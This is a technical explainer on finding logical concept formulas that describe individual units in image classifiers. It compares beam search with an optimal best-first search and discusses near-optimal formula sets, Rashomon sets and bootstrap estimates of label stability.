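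La Rosa and colleagues introduced admissible estimates to this field in 2023 to make beam search faster. Their method, MMESH ("min-max extension per sample heuristic"), uses information about each concept in each image. It records how many pixels the concept covers, at how many of those pixels the unit fires, the largest rectangle that fits inside the concept's area, and the smallest rectangle that encloses it.

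For example, suppose a unit fires at 50 pixels of a photograph. "Table" covers 200 pixels, including 30 where the unit fires, and "white" covers 150, including 25 where it fires. The rectangles that enclose the two areas overlap in 40 pixels. MMESH estimates the score of "table OR white" on this photograph in three steps:

1. The formula can cover at most 30 + 25 = 55 firing pixels, but the unit fires at only 50, so the limit is 50.
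2. The two areas can't share more than the 40 pixels where their rectangles overlap, so together they cover at least 200 + 150 − 40 = 310 pixels.
3. The union of the formula's mask and the unit's mask is smallest when the formula covers all 50 firing pixels, which makes it 310. The score is therefore at most 50/310, or 0.16.

Without the rectangles, "white" might lie almost entirely on the table. We could then be sure only that the formula covers at least 200 pixels, and the limit would rise to 0.25. For a whole dataset, MMESH adds up the intersections and unions over all images before dividing.

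The search then computes exact scores in order, starting with the formula that has the highest estimate. It can stop when the next estimate is lower than all the scores in the current beam. La Rosa and colleagues tested several versions of the estimate on 100 units of a ResNet-18:

| What the estimate uses | Formulas scored per unit, on average |
|---|---|
| No estimate (plain beam search) | 39,656 |
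| Sizes of the concepts' masks | 23,602 |
| Overlap of each concept with the unit | 5,990 |
| Overlap, mask sizes and rectangles (MMESH) | 129 |

The time per unit fell from more than an hour to less than two minutes. The standard deviation for MMESH was 712 formulas, much larger than the mean, so a few units must still have needed far more work than the rest.

MMESH makes beam search faster but doesn't change the formula it returns. The estimates guarantee that the search finds the best formula among the extensions of those in the beam, but it still can't find "bedroom AND white" if the beam contains only "bed".

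### One label or several

To search beyond the beam, La Rosa and Gilpin need estimates for billions of formulas, so each estimate has to be very cheap. They again distinguish locations with a single label from locations with several. For each concept, they count four groups of locations, depending on whether the unit fires there and whether the location has other labels too. In the twelve-location example, the counts are:

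| Concept | Firing, one label | Firing, several labels | Silent, one label | Silent, several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| bedroom | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| white | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| sofa | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We add the two firing counts together, and separately the two silent counts, to get the numbers for the earlier IoU formula. "Bedroom", for example, scores 4 ÷ (4 + 2).

AND removes all single-label locations, and AND NOT removes none. OR adds the two concepts' single-label counts, because the concepts can't share these locations. These results are all exact and don't require looking at the masks.

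Locations with several labels are harder, because the counts don't show how far two concepts overlap. They do set limits, though. Suppose the unit fires at m such locations in an image, of which the existing formula covers a and the new concept covers b. The extended formula then covers:

| Step | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| OR | the larger of a and b | a + b, or m if that is smaller |
| AND | a + b − m, or 0 if that is negative | the smaller of a and b |
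| AND NOT | a − b, or 0 if that is negative | the smaller of a and m − b |

If the unit fires at 50 pixels of a photograph that all have several labels, and "table" covers 30 of them and "white" covers 25, then "table AND white" covers between 5 and 25. The minimum is 5 because 30 and 25 add up to 5 more than 50. The same rules apply to silent locations with several labels.

For "bedroom AND white" in the twelve-location example, the lower and upper limits are equal. Both concepts cover all four firing locations, so the formula covers at least 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 of them and at most 4. The silent locations they cover each have only one of the two labels, so AND excludes them. The search can therefore compute the formula's score, 4/4 = 1, from these counts alone.

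For the pairs of concepts that the search has recorded as never overlapping, the counts for locations with several labels are exact too.

The search can apply the limits to each image separately or to totals for the whole dataset. Totals are quicker but less precise. Suppose "table" covers ten firing pixels in one photograph and none in another, while "white" covers none in the first and ten in the second. The totals allow "table AND white" to cover up to ten firing pixels, but the counts for each photograph show that it covers none. The search uses totals for every formula it considers and makes the per-image estimate only for those that still look promising.

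### What an extension could reach

Limits on individual formulas aren't enough to make the search fast, because the search would still have to create every formula to estimate its score. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore also estimate the best score that any extension of a formula could reach, which lets the search discard thousands of formulas at once.

The estimate depends on which operators come next:

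- **Only OR.** The formula keeps all its silent locations. In the best case, it gains as many firing locations as the best remaining concepts cover, up to the total number where the unit fires.
- **Only AND.** The formula can't gain firing locations, and it loses all those with a single label. In the best case, it loses every silent location.
- **Only AND NOT.** The formula keeps every location that has a single label, including the silent ones. It can lose silent locations that have several labels.
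- **A mixture of operators.** The search takes the highest firing count and the lowest silent count that any of the operators involved allows.

In the twelve-location example, "sofa" covers one firing location and one silent one, and the formula has room for one more concept. With OR, the best concept could bring the number of firing locations covered up to four, but the silent location stays covered, so the score can't exceed 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80. With AND, at most one firing location stays covered, so the limit is 1/4. With AND NOT, the limit is 1/5 because the silent location's only label is "sofa", so excluding another concept can't remove it.

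The same calculation for all four concepts gives the limits below, with the best score that an extension actually reaches in brackets.

| First concept | Then OR | Then AND | Then AND NOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 1.00 (0.80) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.75 (0.75) |
| bedroom | 0.67 (0.67) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| white | 0.67 (0.67) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| sofa | 0.80 (0.80) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.20 (0.20) |

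Only the limit for "bed" followed by OR is too high. The estimate assumes that another concept could add location 4 without adding any silent locations, but "bedroom", "white" and "sofa" each add at least one.

### Searching from the highest limit

The search keeps a queue of unfinished formulas and always works on the one with the highest limit, a method called best-first search. It also keeps a threshold, a score that at least one formula is known to reach. Whenever the threshold rises, the search removes every formula in the queue whose limit is below the new threshold.

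With a maximum length of two, the search on the twelve-location example goes as follows:

1. "Bed" has an exact score of 0.75, so the threshold starts there. This removes six of the twelve entries in the table above, including every way of extending "bedroom" and "white" except AND.
2. Three of the remaining entries have a limit of 1.00. Suppose the search starts with "bedroom" followed by AND. It finds that "bedroom AND white" scores exactly 1, and the threshold rises to 1.
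3. This removes "sofa" followed by OR, along with the other extensions of "bed" that can't reach 1.
4. "Bed" followed by OR still has a limit of 1.00, so the search has to look at its three extensions. Their estimates are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.67, and it discards them all. "White" followed by AND leads only to weaker formulas and to "white AND bedroom", which is the same formula in another order.

This search finds "bedroom AND white", which the narrow beam misses, even though "bed" is the best single concept. It keeps "bedroom" in the queue despite its lower score because a longer formula containing it could still score higher.

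The result must be optimal because no step can remove the best formula. Some formula reaches the threshold, so the best formula's score is at least that high. The limits are never too low, so every limit on the way to the best formula is at least as high as its score. The search therefore keeps a route to the best formula, or to another with the same score, until it has scored that formula or shown that nothing left in the queue can do better.

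La Rosa and Gilpin add a step that saves a lot of computation on data with many overlapping labels. Scoring a formula such as "(A AND B) OR C" also gives the exact counts for "A AND B". The search uses these counts to correct its estimates for every other queued formula that starts the same way, such as "(A AND B) OR D". It corrects the estimates for between 2,000 and 3,000 queued formulas per unit, and many of them no longer need scoring.

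### Runtime on three datasets

La Rosa and Gilpin compared their search with three kinds of beam search on 50 units from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on Places365. They used a maximum formula length of three, a beam width of five and each unit's top 0.5 per cent of activations. The labels overlap only in the third dataset. The table gives the average time per unit, in seconds, on one graphics card.

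| Dataset | Optimal search | Beam search with the new estimates | Beam search with MMESH | Plain beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (25 concepts, no overlap) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| ADE20K (847 concepts, no overlap) | 91 | 12 | 38 | 450 |
| Broden (1,198 concepts, frequent overlap) | 5,768 | 123 | 102 | 5,929 |

On Broden, the optimal search takes about as long as plain beam search, even though it covers a much larger set of formulas. It estimates scores for about 128 million formulas per unit, extends about 354,000 of them and computes an exact score for 47 on average. For the other two networks tested, it is slower than plain beam search, by 4 per cent for AlexNet and 17 per cent for DenseNet-161.

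The guided beam searches are a more relevant comparison for the optimal search, since nobody needs plain beam search any more. They are about fifty times faster than the optimal search on Broden. For all 512 units of a ResNet-18 layer, the optimal search would take about 34 days on one graphics card, and the beam search with the new estimates would take less than 18 hours.

La Rosa and Gilpin describe their estimates as competitive with or better than MMESH for guiding a beam. On Broden, the new estimates are slower than MMESH for ResNet and DenseNet and slightly faster for AlexNet. Their main advantage is that they need only counts, so they also work on data without rectangles, such as text. Widening the beam also adds little time. On ADE20K, increasing the width from 5 to 20 raised the time per unit from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes with the new estimates, and from 0.62 to 2.84 minutes with MMESH.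 A much wider beam is therefore an obvious compromise, but the published tests don't measure how many of the missed formulas it would recover.

### How often beam search misses the best formula

On Broden, La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search and the optimal search gave different formulas for 9 to 39 per cent of units, depending on the network. They sorted the differences into three categories. In the first, the optimal formula contains different concepts and has a higher IoU. In the second and third, it joins the same concepts differently, with a higher IoU in the second and the same IoU in the third. Their conference slides add a fourth network, EfficientViT, a newer design based on vision transformers.

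| Network | Units with different formulas | Different concepts | Same concepts, different IoU | Same concepts, same IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% |

(The last three columns divide up the units with different formulas.)

La Rosa and Gilpin call all these beam-search results non-optimal, which slightly overstates the problem. If an optimal formula is one with the highest IoU, then all formulas that tie for the highest IoU are optimal. Excluding the ties in the last column, beam search missed the highest IoU for about 7 per cent of ResNet units, 23 per cent of AlexNet units and 28 per cent of DenseNet units.

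The differences in score are usually small. Where the two searches disagree, the mean IoU rises from 0.046 to 0.049 for AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 for DenseNet, similar to the earlier rise from 0.073 to 0.077 for ResNet. Averaged over a whole layer, these gains are less than 0.001, so they hardly affect earlier findings about average fit. They matter more to anyone who wants to know what a particular unit responds to.

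Unit 30 of the ResNet-18 is a good example:

| Search | Formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | (interior balcony OR indoor control tower) OR home dinette | 0.0875 |
| Optimal | (table AND dining room) OR interior balcony | 0.1001 |

The beam-search formula lists three kinds of scene, which suggests that the unit responds to whole rooms. The optimal formula fits 14 per cent better and points to the tables in dining rooms. Beam search could have found it only by keeping "table AND dining room" at length two, because no other order of the three concepts gives the same formula. With that pair in the beam, the search would have tried adding "interior balcony" and found the better score. It must therefore have dropped the pair, or dropped both "table" and "dining room" earlier.

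Other units show the same thing. For unit 56, beam search returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.0451, while the best formula is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", at 0.0508. To reach the best formula, beam search would have to keep "table OR chair", which also includes every table and chair in offices, kitchens and restaurants. These extra locations lower its score, so beam search drops it before adding "AND dining room".

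For unit 87, beam search finds "(alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall", which scores 0.0791. The best formula is "(floor AND corridor) OR alley", which scores 0.0908. Beam search joined the two scenes first, so it could no longer restrict the corridor alone to its floor. It seems to have compensated by excluding walls from both scenes. La Rosa and Gilpin report that differences in the first category often involve AND or AND NOT, which fits these examples.

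The third category affects how a formula reads. For unit 91, beam search returns "(pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky" and the optimal search returns "(pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent". Both score 0.0611, presumably because no pixel is labelled both "tent" and "sky". As with the ball-pit formula, the second version is preferable because it doesn't attach an untested exception to tents. The optimal search returned the clearer version in all the published examples of this kind, but it isn't guaranteed to do so, because its guarantee covers only the score, which is the same for both versions.

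The optimal formula may also owe some of its advantage to chance. A search that covers 15 billion formulas has many more opportunities to fit chance patterns in the data than one that scores 54,000. The mean gain of 0.004 is well below the margin of 0.025 we calculated earlier for three-concept formulas, if we count each image as one observation. La Rosa and Gilpin guarantee the best fit on the probing dataset but don't test whether the advantage holds on other images. Scoring both formulas on a separate set of images would settle this for each unit and take very little time.

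### Why concepts that never overlap are easier

The optimal search takes 91 seconds per unit on ADE20K and more than an hour and a half on Broden, although Broden has only about 40 per cent more concepts. The main difference is that no location in this version of ADE20K has more than one label. Every estimate for an individual formula is therefore exact, and the search needs to score only one formula per unit to confirm its answer.

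As we saw with Cityscapes, only OR is useful on such data. Finding the best formula then means choosing up to three concepts to join with OR. Their firing and silent counts simply add up, so the score is

IoU = (sum of firing counts) ÷ (n + sum of silent counts)

where n is the number of locations where the unit fires. Mathematicians call the task of maximising such a ratio of sums fractional optimisation, and it has a simple solution that doesn't require a search through combinations.

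The key is that a set of concepts scores more than some value J exactly when

sum of (firing − J × silent) > J × n

Each concept's term on the left-hand side doesn't depend on which others we choose, so for a given J, the best set is the concepts with the largest positive values of firing − J × silent. We can start with any achievable score as J, pick the best set, use its score as the new J, and repeat until the score stops rising.

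Suppose a unit fires at 12 locations in a set of street photographs, and we want the best formula with up to two concepts. "Car" covers 5 locations where the unit fires and 5 where it doesn't, while "bus" and "truck" each cover 3 where it fires and none where it doesn't. "Car" is the best single concept, with a score of 5/17, or 0.29.

| J | Value of "car" | Value of "bus" | Value of "truck" | Best pair | Score |
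|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | car OR bus | 0.47 |
| 0.47 | 2.6 | 3 | 3 | bus OR truck | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | bus OR truck | 0.50 |

In the last row, the best pair has a total value of 6, which equals J × n, so no pair can score more than 0.50. Each round needs only one pass through the vocabulary, and the method would work the same way for 847 concepts.

A beam of one would still fail here because it would keep "car" and return "car OR bus" or "car OR truck", both of which score 0.47. Separate labels make it easier to guarantee the best formula, but they don't make beam search reliable at every width.

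This method fails when labels overlap, because the value of a concept then depends on the others in the formula. If two concepts cover the same firing locations, adding the second gains nothing. AND also becomes useful, so a concept that scores badly alone may still belong in the best formula.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only the formulas in the searched set, which never repeat a concept and grow from left to right. Section two's example of white beds and brown tables is outside that set, so the optimal search would miss it, as beam search does. The guarantee also requires that the operators never make a formula true where both of its parts are false. Otherwise the four counts no longer give the IoU, and La Rosa and Gilpin warn that the search could return a formula that isn't the best.

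The optimal search is slow for units that match no concept well, because when many formulas have similarly low scores, the threshold stays low and removes little from the queue. La Rosa and Gilpin see little point in finding the best formula for a unit whose IoU is below 0.04. They suggest running beam search first and using the optimal search only for units that look interpretable. The beam-search result could also give the optimal search a higher starting threshold. For unit 30, the optimal search could then immediately discard anything with a limit below 0.0875.

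This would save time but could hide some of the errors that the optimal search is meant to find. For the DenseNet units where the two searches disagree, the mean IoU is 0.039 with beam search and 0.041 with the optimal search, so some of these units may be below the cut-off only because beam search missed a better formula. A slightly lower cut-off for the first pass would avoid most of these cases.

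Data with few single-label locations are also difficult, because the search then has to use the less precise limits. In the language data of Mu and Andreas, almost no sentence pair has only one label, so La Rosa and Gilpin expect their search to be slow there. Broden probably has some of the same problem, since nearly every pixel has a colour label, so a pixel inside a labelled object has at least two labels.

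Longer formulas are also harder to search, because the estimates assume that the search can always add the concepts that cover the most firing locations without adding the silent locations those concepts also cover. This may be only slightly too optimistic with one concept left to add, but with several left, almost every formula seems able to reach a high score. For "sofa" in the twelve-location example, the limit rises from 0.80 with one more concept to 1.00 with two. The higher limit is correct here, because "(sofa OR bed) AND bedroom" does score 1, but on real data most of these high limits can't be reached. La Rosa and Gilpin report that their search already behaves much like one that works through all formulas length by length. They test it only up to length three, so the ten-concept formulas of Mu and Andreas are still not guaranteed to be the best.

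## How many formulas fit a neuron almost equally well

An optimal search guarantees that no allowed formula scores higher than the one it returns, but other formulas may score almost as high. For unit 41 of the ResNet-18, the best formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with an IoU of 0.0691, while "(butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat" scores 0.0687. A researcher who reports only the best formula tells readers that the unit responds to pink mountains, although a formula without mountains fits nearly as well.

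### What to count

A unit's near-optimal set contains every allowed formula whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The tolerance can be a fixed difference or a percentage of the best score. A percentage makes more sense for real units. If the best score is 0.07, for example, a fixed tolerance of 0.25 would admit every formula, including those that never overlap with the unit.

In the twelve-location example, where the best score is 1, a tolerance of 0.25 is quite strict. Six formulas with up to two concepts score at least 0.75, if we count reorderings once:

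| Mask | Formulas | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | bedroom AND white | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | bed OR sofa | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3 | bed; bed AND bedroom; bed AND white; bed AND NOT sofa | 0.75 |

These six formulas have only three masks, so the size of the set depends on what we count. The difference grows quickly with length. If we keep the cut-off at 0.75, the counts are:

| Maximum length | Wordings | Logically different formulas | Masks |
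|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 58 | 25 | 3 |

Allowing a third concept adds 48 wordings but no new masks, so saying that 58 formulas fit this unit well would greatly exaggerate how uncertain its description is. Counting masks is a better way to judge how many different sets of locations fit the unit, but logically different formulas still matter to anyone choosing new test images.

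On real data, counting masks can exaggerate too. Suppose a two-concept formula is in the set and would stay there if it lost another 1 per cent of its score. We can then add a third concept with OR, even if the unit never fires there, as long as the concept is small enough. Broden has 63,305 images, so a unit that fires at 0.5 per cent of locations covers an area equal to about 317 images. If the formula covers an equally large area and scores 0.07, the third concept can add about six images' worth of pixels where the unit doesn't fire. An object that appears in 491 images, the average for Broden's object labels, and fills 1 per cent of each adds less than five images' worth. Many small objects would therefore qualify, and each would produce a new mask.

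A useful count should leave out such additions. One way is to drop a formula if removing one of its concepts doesn't lower its score. In the table of six formulas, this leaves "bedroom AND white", "bed OR sofa" and "bed", one for each mask.

### Exact ties

Two formulas can tie exactly because they have the same mask, or because different masks happen to give the same score. In the example, "bedroom" and "white" tie by coincidence, and their scores would differ for a slightly different unit.

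Formulas with different concepts should rarely have exactly the same score when masks cover millions of pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin report that whenever beam search and the optimal search returned formulas with different concepts, the formulas' scores also differed, though rounding sometimes hides the difference.

The two versions of the ball-pit formula from section two, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", are a same-mask tie. In general, "(X OR Y) AND NOT Z" and "(Y AND NOT Z) OR X" have the same mask exactly when X and Z never overlap.

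How much a tie matters to a reader depends on why the concepts never overlap. For unit 92 of the ResNet-18, "(highway OR bridge) AND NOT sky" ties with "(highway AND NOT sky) OR bridge" at 0.044. A pixel on a bridge isn't sky, so excluding sky from bridges is redundant but harmless. Unit 15 of the DenseNet-161 has a similar tie involving harbours, hay and sky. A dining room, by contrast, could contain a ball pit. But both are scene labels, and annotators normally give a photograph only one, so even a photograph of a ball pit in a dining room might not break the tie unless the annotators gave it both labels.

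The two searches returned different formulas with exactly the same score for about 1.5 per cent of ResNet-18 units, 0.5 per cent of AlexNet units and 10.5 per cent of DenseNet-161 units. These figures are minimums for how often ties occur, because both searches may return the same formula even when others tie with it. The optimal search replaces its current best formula only when another scores higher, so it reports whichever of the tied formulas it scored first.

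### Near ties between different concepts

Near ties often involve different concepts. These four pairs come from the same ResNet-18:

| Unit | Optimal formula | IoU | Beam-search formula | IoU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 | 0.1% |
| 70 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 | (bed OR ball pit) OR pillow | 0.0610 | 0.2% |
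| 41 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 | (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 | 0.6% |
| 39 | (pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool | 0.0466 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | 6.7% |

The two formulas for unit 45 both broadly describe houses and roofs and differ only in what they exclude, so a reader shouldn't conclude much from either exclusion. For unit 41, both formulas include butcher's shops but disagree about the rest. The formulas for unit 39 share only "pillow", and one suggests bedding while the other adds pool tables and swimming pools. But the gap for unit 39 is much larger, so a 5 per cent tolerance would leave out the beam-search formula.

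The gap of 0.0004 for unit 41 corresponds to about a quarter of the area of one photograph, if the search used all of Broden and the formula's mask is as large as the unit's. A few extra pictures of butcher's counters or pink mountains could easily reverse the order.

Some formulas with nearly equal scores are closer in meaning than they look. For unit 20 of AlexNet, "(grey OR white) AND person" scores 0.0293 and "(person AND NOT black) AND NOT brown" scores 0.0287. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the second formula covers people in every colour except black and brown, including everything the first covers. Comparing the masks would reveal this overlap, which a comparison of the concept lists would miss because they share only "person".

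When scores are low, formulas that cover entirely separate locations can fit a unit equally well. A formula with score J must cover at least a fraction J of the unit's firing locations, so at most 1/J formulas with that score can have no locations in common. At a score of 0.05, as many as twenty formulas could fit equally well without overlapping. Above 0.5, any two formulas must overlap, which is one reason the high-scoring example has such a tidy near-optimal set.

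For each of three networks, La Rosa and Gilpin published examples for the first nine units on which the two searches disagreed. In 6 of the 27 pairs of formulas, the beam-search formula scores within 1 per cent of the best, and in 12 it scores within 5 per cent. We can't extend these proportions to all units, because when both searches return the same formula, we don't learn how close the runner-up is, and it might be very close. La Rosa and Gilpin also give only two formulas per unit and don't count the others that score nearly as well, so we don't know how many there are.

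They acknowledge that several formulas may share the highest IoU, or have similar scores while using very different concepts. They list returning every solution within a threshold as a possible remedy, but warn that a longer answer is harder to interpret.

Allowing longer formulas, another remedy they suggest, would solve only part of the problem. If two near-tied formulas cover different firing locations, a longer formula can join them and describe both. But in the example, "bedroom" and "white" cover the same four firing locations, so "bedroom OR white" only combines their silent locations and scores just 0.5. "Bedroom AND white" helps only because the two labels cover different silent locations, which it excludes. If the two labels always occurred together, no formula could show which of them mattered.

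### Rashomon sets

Statisticians have studied the same problem for predictive models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class whose loss, a measure of prediction error, exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a set tolerance. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

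For neuron formulas, we can replace "loss at most this much higher" with "IoU at most this much lower". The reference can be a beam-search result instead of the best formula. The set then contains every formula it would have contained with the best one as the reference, and perhaps some weaker ones. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes that a Rashomon set also depends on the loss function and the dataset, so a unit's set of near-optimal formulas is specific to the measure and images used.

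Fisher and colleagues distinguish the set found on the available data from the set we would get with unlimited data. A formula can be in one set but not the other. For instance, "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" might be in the first set only because of a few unusual photographs.

The number of near-optimal models can be enormous. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) listed all the near-optimal decision trees for several datasets. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each route through them ends in a leaf that gives the classification. Xin and colleagues scored a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. On Monk2, a standard test dataset, they found about 100 million trees within 10 per cent of the best score. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, they found about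 10¹² within 15 per cent, using a smaller penalty per leaf.

Two trees that apply the same tests in a different order can classify every case identically, so these counts of trees are more like our counts of wordings than our counts of masks. The penalty per leaf does exclude some pointless additions. A similar penalty per concept would rank "bed AND bedroom" below "bed" in the example, although both have the same mask.

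Xin and colleagues also tried to collect good trees without a complete search. On Monk2, a method that samples trees at random found 488 different ones in the 46 seconds that the complete search took to find 100 million. Other methods, which trained trees on many subsets of the data, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods weren't good enough to belong to the near-optimal set. The five formulas left in a beam are likewise a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the near-optimal formulas, since all of them grew from the few shorter formulas that the beam kept.

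### Listing every formula above a cut-off

Xin and colleagues obtained their lists by changing a search for the single best tree, and the same change should work for formulas. The optimal search described earlier discards an unfinished formula when the limit on its score falls below the threshold, which rises as the search finds better formulas. To list the near-optimal set, we would:

1. Run the normal search to find the best score.
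2. Subtract the tolerance to get a cut-off.
3. Run the search again with the threshold fixed at the cut-off, and discard an unfinished formula only if its limit is lower.
4. Save every formula that scores at least the cut-off, instead of only the best one.

The second run can't miss a member of the set, for the same reason that the original search can't miss the best formula.

In the twelve-location example, with a cut-off of 0.75 and a maximum length of two, six of the twelve ways to extend a single concept have a high enough limit: "bed" with each of the three operators, "bedroom" and "white" with AND, and "sofa" with OR. Extending these produces 18 wordings, nine of which score at least 0.75. Adding "bed" on its own gives the ten wordings in the earlier table.

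We would also have to check the search's other shortcuts. Xin and colleagues switched off two rules that were safe for finding the best tree but could have removed near-optimal ones. La Rosa and Gilpin's search ignores AND NOT clauses that exclude nothing, so it would leave out "bed AND NOT sofa". Such omissions don't affect a count of distinct masks, but they would make a count of logically different formulas too low.

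A lower cut-off adds work to the search, because fewer unfinished formulas fall below it. La Rosa and Gilpin don't test this change, and a broad tolerance could make their search much slower.

The calculation is far easier when labels never overlap, because we can reuse the previous section's method of giving each concept a value, with J set to the cut-off. In the street example, the best pair scores 0.50, so a tolerance of 10 per cent gives a cut-off of 0.45. Each concept's value is then the number of its locations where the neuron fires, minus 0.45 times the number where it is silent. A pair qualifies if its two values add up to at least 0.45 × 12 = 5.4. "Car" has a value of 2.75, and "bus" and "truck" have values of 3 each, so all three pairs qualify.

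The version of ADE20K with 847 concepts has about 101 million combinations of three. A computer could check all of them for a unit by simple addition, so brute force would be enough to get an exact count for this dataset.

### Choosing the tolerance by resampling images

Any fixed percentage is somewhat arbitrary. It is better to ask which formulas could plausibly have scored highest if the researchers had collected slightly different images. We can simulate this with the bootstrap, which draws images at random from the probing dataset, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some images appear several times and others not at all.

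Suppose the twelve-location example consists of three photographs, showing the bedroom, the white wall and the dark sofa. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three photographs in order. In eight of them, the bedroom is missing and the unit never fires. The other 19 give these scores:

| Photographs drawn | Number of ways | bed | white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom three times | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
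| Bedroom twice, wall once | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Bedroom twice, sofa once | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bedroom once, sofa twice | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| One of each | 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bedroom once, wall twice | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

On the original data, "bed" scores 0.75 and "white" scores 0.67. But "white" scores higher than "bed" in 10 of the 19 resamples, because its score depends heavily on whether the resample includes the wall. "Bedroom" also scores 0.67 on the original data, yet it never scores higher than "bed" in the resamples, because the bedroom photograph alone determines both scores. The size of the gap between two formulas therefore doesn't by itself show how easily resampling can reverse their order.

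Researchers could keep each formula that has a higher IoU than the original winner in, say, at least 5 per cent of resamples, instead of applying the same tolerance to every formula. To avoid repeating the search for each resample, they can list the formulas above a low IoU cut-off and store the number of locations in the intersection and in the union for each formula and image. They can then compute each new IoU by adding up the stored numbers for the images drawn and dividing the total intersection by the total union.

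Bootstrap resampling can't show whether "bedroom" would beat "bed" in other bedrooms, because the example has only one. Formulas with the same mask also stay tied in every resample, because resampling adds no new combinations of labels. The winning formula keeps some unfair advantage, since the resamples copy the accidental matches that helped it win.

Mathematical methods can also set a tolerance, but they tend to be very cautious. Fisher and colleagues calculate how much to widen the tolerance so that the set found on the available data probably includes a given member of the true set. If we take 63,305 images as independent, allow losses to differ by at most 1 per image and accept a 5 per cent risk, their formula adds 0.011 to the tolerance. This is only a rough guide because IoU is not an average over images, but 0.011 is a sixth of unit 41's score. Fisher and colleagues consider their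 intervals too wide to be practical and use a bootstrap instead.

Xin and colleagues ask how large the tolerance must be for the set to include the tree that is best after part of the data is removed. If the best tree on the full data scores 0.20, a tolerance of 10 per cent is enough, whichever 1 per cent of cases is removed. No such guarantee is possible for a unit that fires at only 0.5 per cent of locations, because 1 per cent of the images could contain every location where it fires.

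### Bootstrap prediction sets

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to give each neuron a set of possible labels. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any procedure that returns a label:

1. Draw 100 bootstrap samples from the probing dataset.
2. Run the labelling procedure on each sample and record the winner.
3. Sort the labels by how often they won.
4. Add labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

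Yan and colleagues tested it with Network Dissection and with CLIP-Dissect, which chooses the concept that best matches how strongly a neuron responds to each image as a whole. Both methods return single concepts, so the results don't show how stable formulas are. The table gives, for three networks, the average share of runs that produced the most frequent label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90 per cent of runs.

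| Network | Network Dissection: top label | Labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

(ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Base is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50.)

Even with a list of about 1,200 single concepts, the label from one run of Network Dissection can be unreliable. For ConvNeXt-Base, each neuron's most frequent label came up in barely more than a quarter of the runs on average.

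The method guarantees that the set probably contains the concept most similar to the neuron over all possible images. This guarantee assumes that the list of candidates includes that concept and that its true score is strictly higher than every other candidate's.

Suppose k of the K runs found a concept in the set. If the desired concept is not in the set, at least those k runs failed to find it. If runs fail independently with probability p, the chance that the set contains the desired concept is at least the chance that fewer than k of the K runs fail.

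The published theorem gives a different bound, the chance of fewer than K − k failures. This can't be what Yan and colleagues intended, because the guarantee would get weaker as the set covered more runs and would fall to zero if one concept came first in all 100. The end of their proof gives another version of the bound.

A more serious problem is that the runs are not independent. The proof treats them as separate samples from all possible images, but they all reuse the same probing dataset. If white beds are over-represented in that dataset, most of the runs will make the same mistake. The percentages are a useful measure of stability, but I would not rely on the guarantee.

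The gap assumption is even harder to satisfy for formulas. Formulas that hold at the same places in all possible images have no gap at all, so we would have to treat them as one candidate. Near ties require huge amounts of data. For IoU, p is at most 5 per cent if the number of independent observations in the union is at least

2 × ln(2 × number of candidates ÷ 0.05) ÷ gap²

With Broden's 15 billion possible formulas and a true gap of 0.0004, as measured for unit 41, this comes to about 340 million observations. For unit 39, with a gap of 0.0031, it is about 5.6 million. Both figures are far higher than the number of images in Broden.

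Running the method on formulas would also take longer. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 bootstrap runs added only about 30 per cent to the total time, because the runs share the slowest step, computing the network's responses. With formulas, the search itself is slow. At La Rosa and Gilpin's speeds on Broden, 100 optimal searches would take almost a week per unit, and 100 beam searches with their estimates about three and a half hours.

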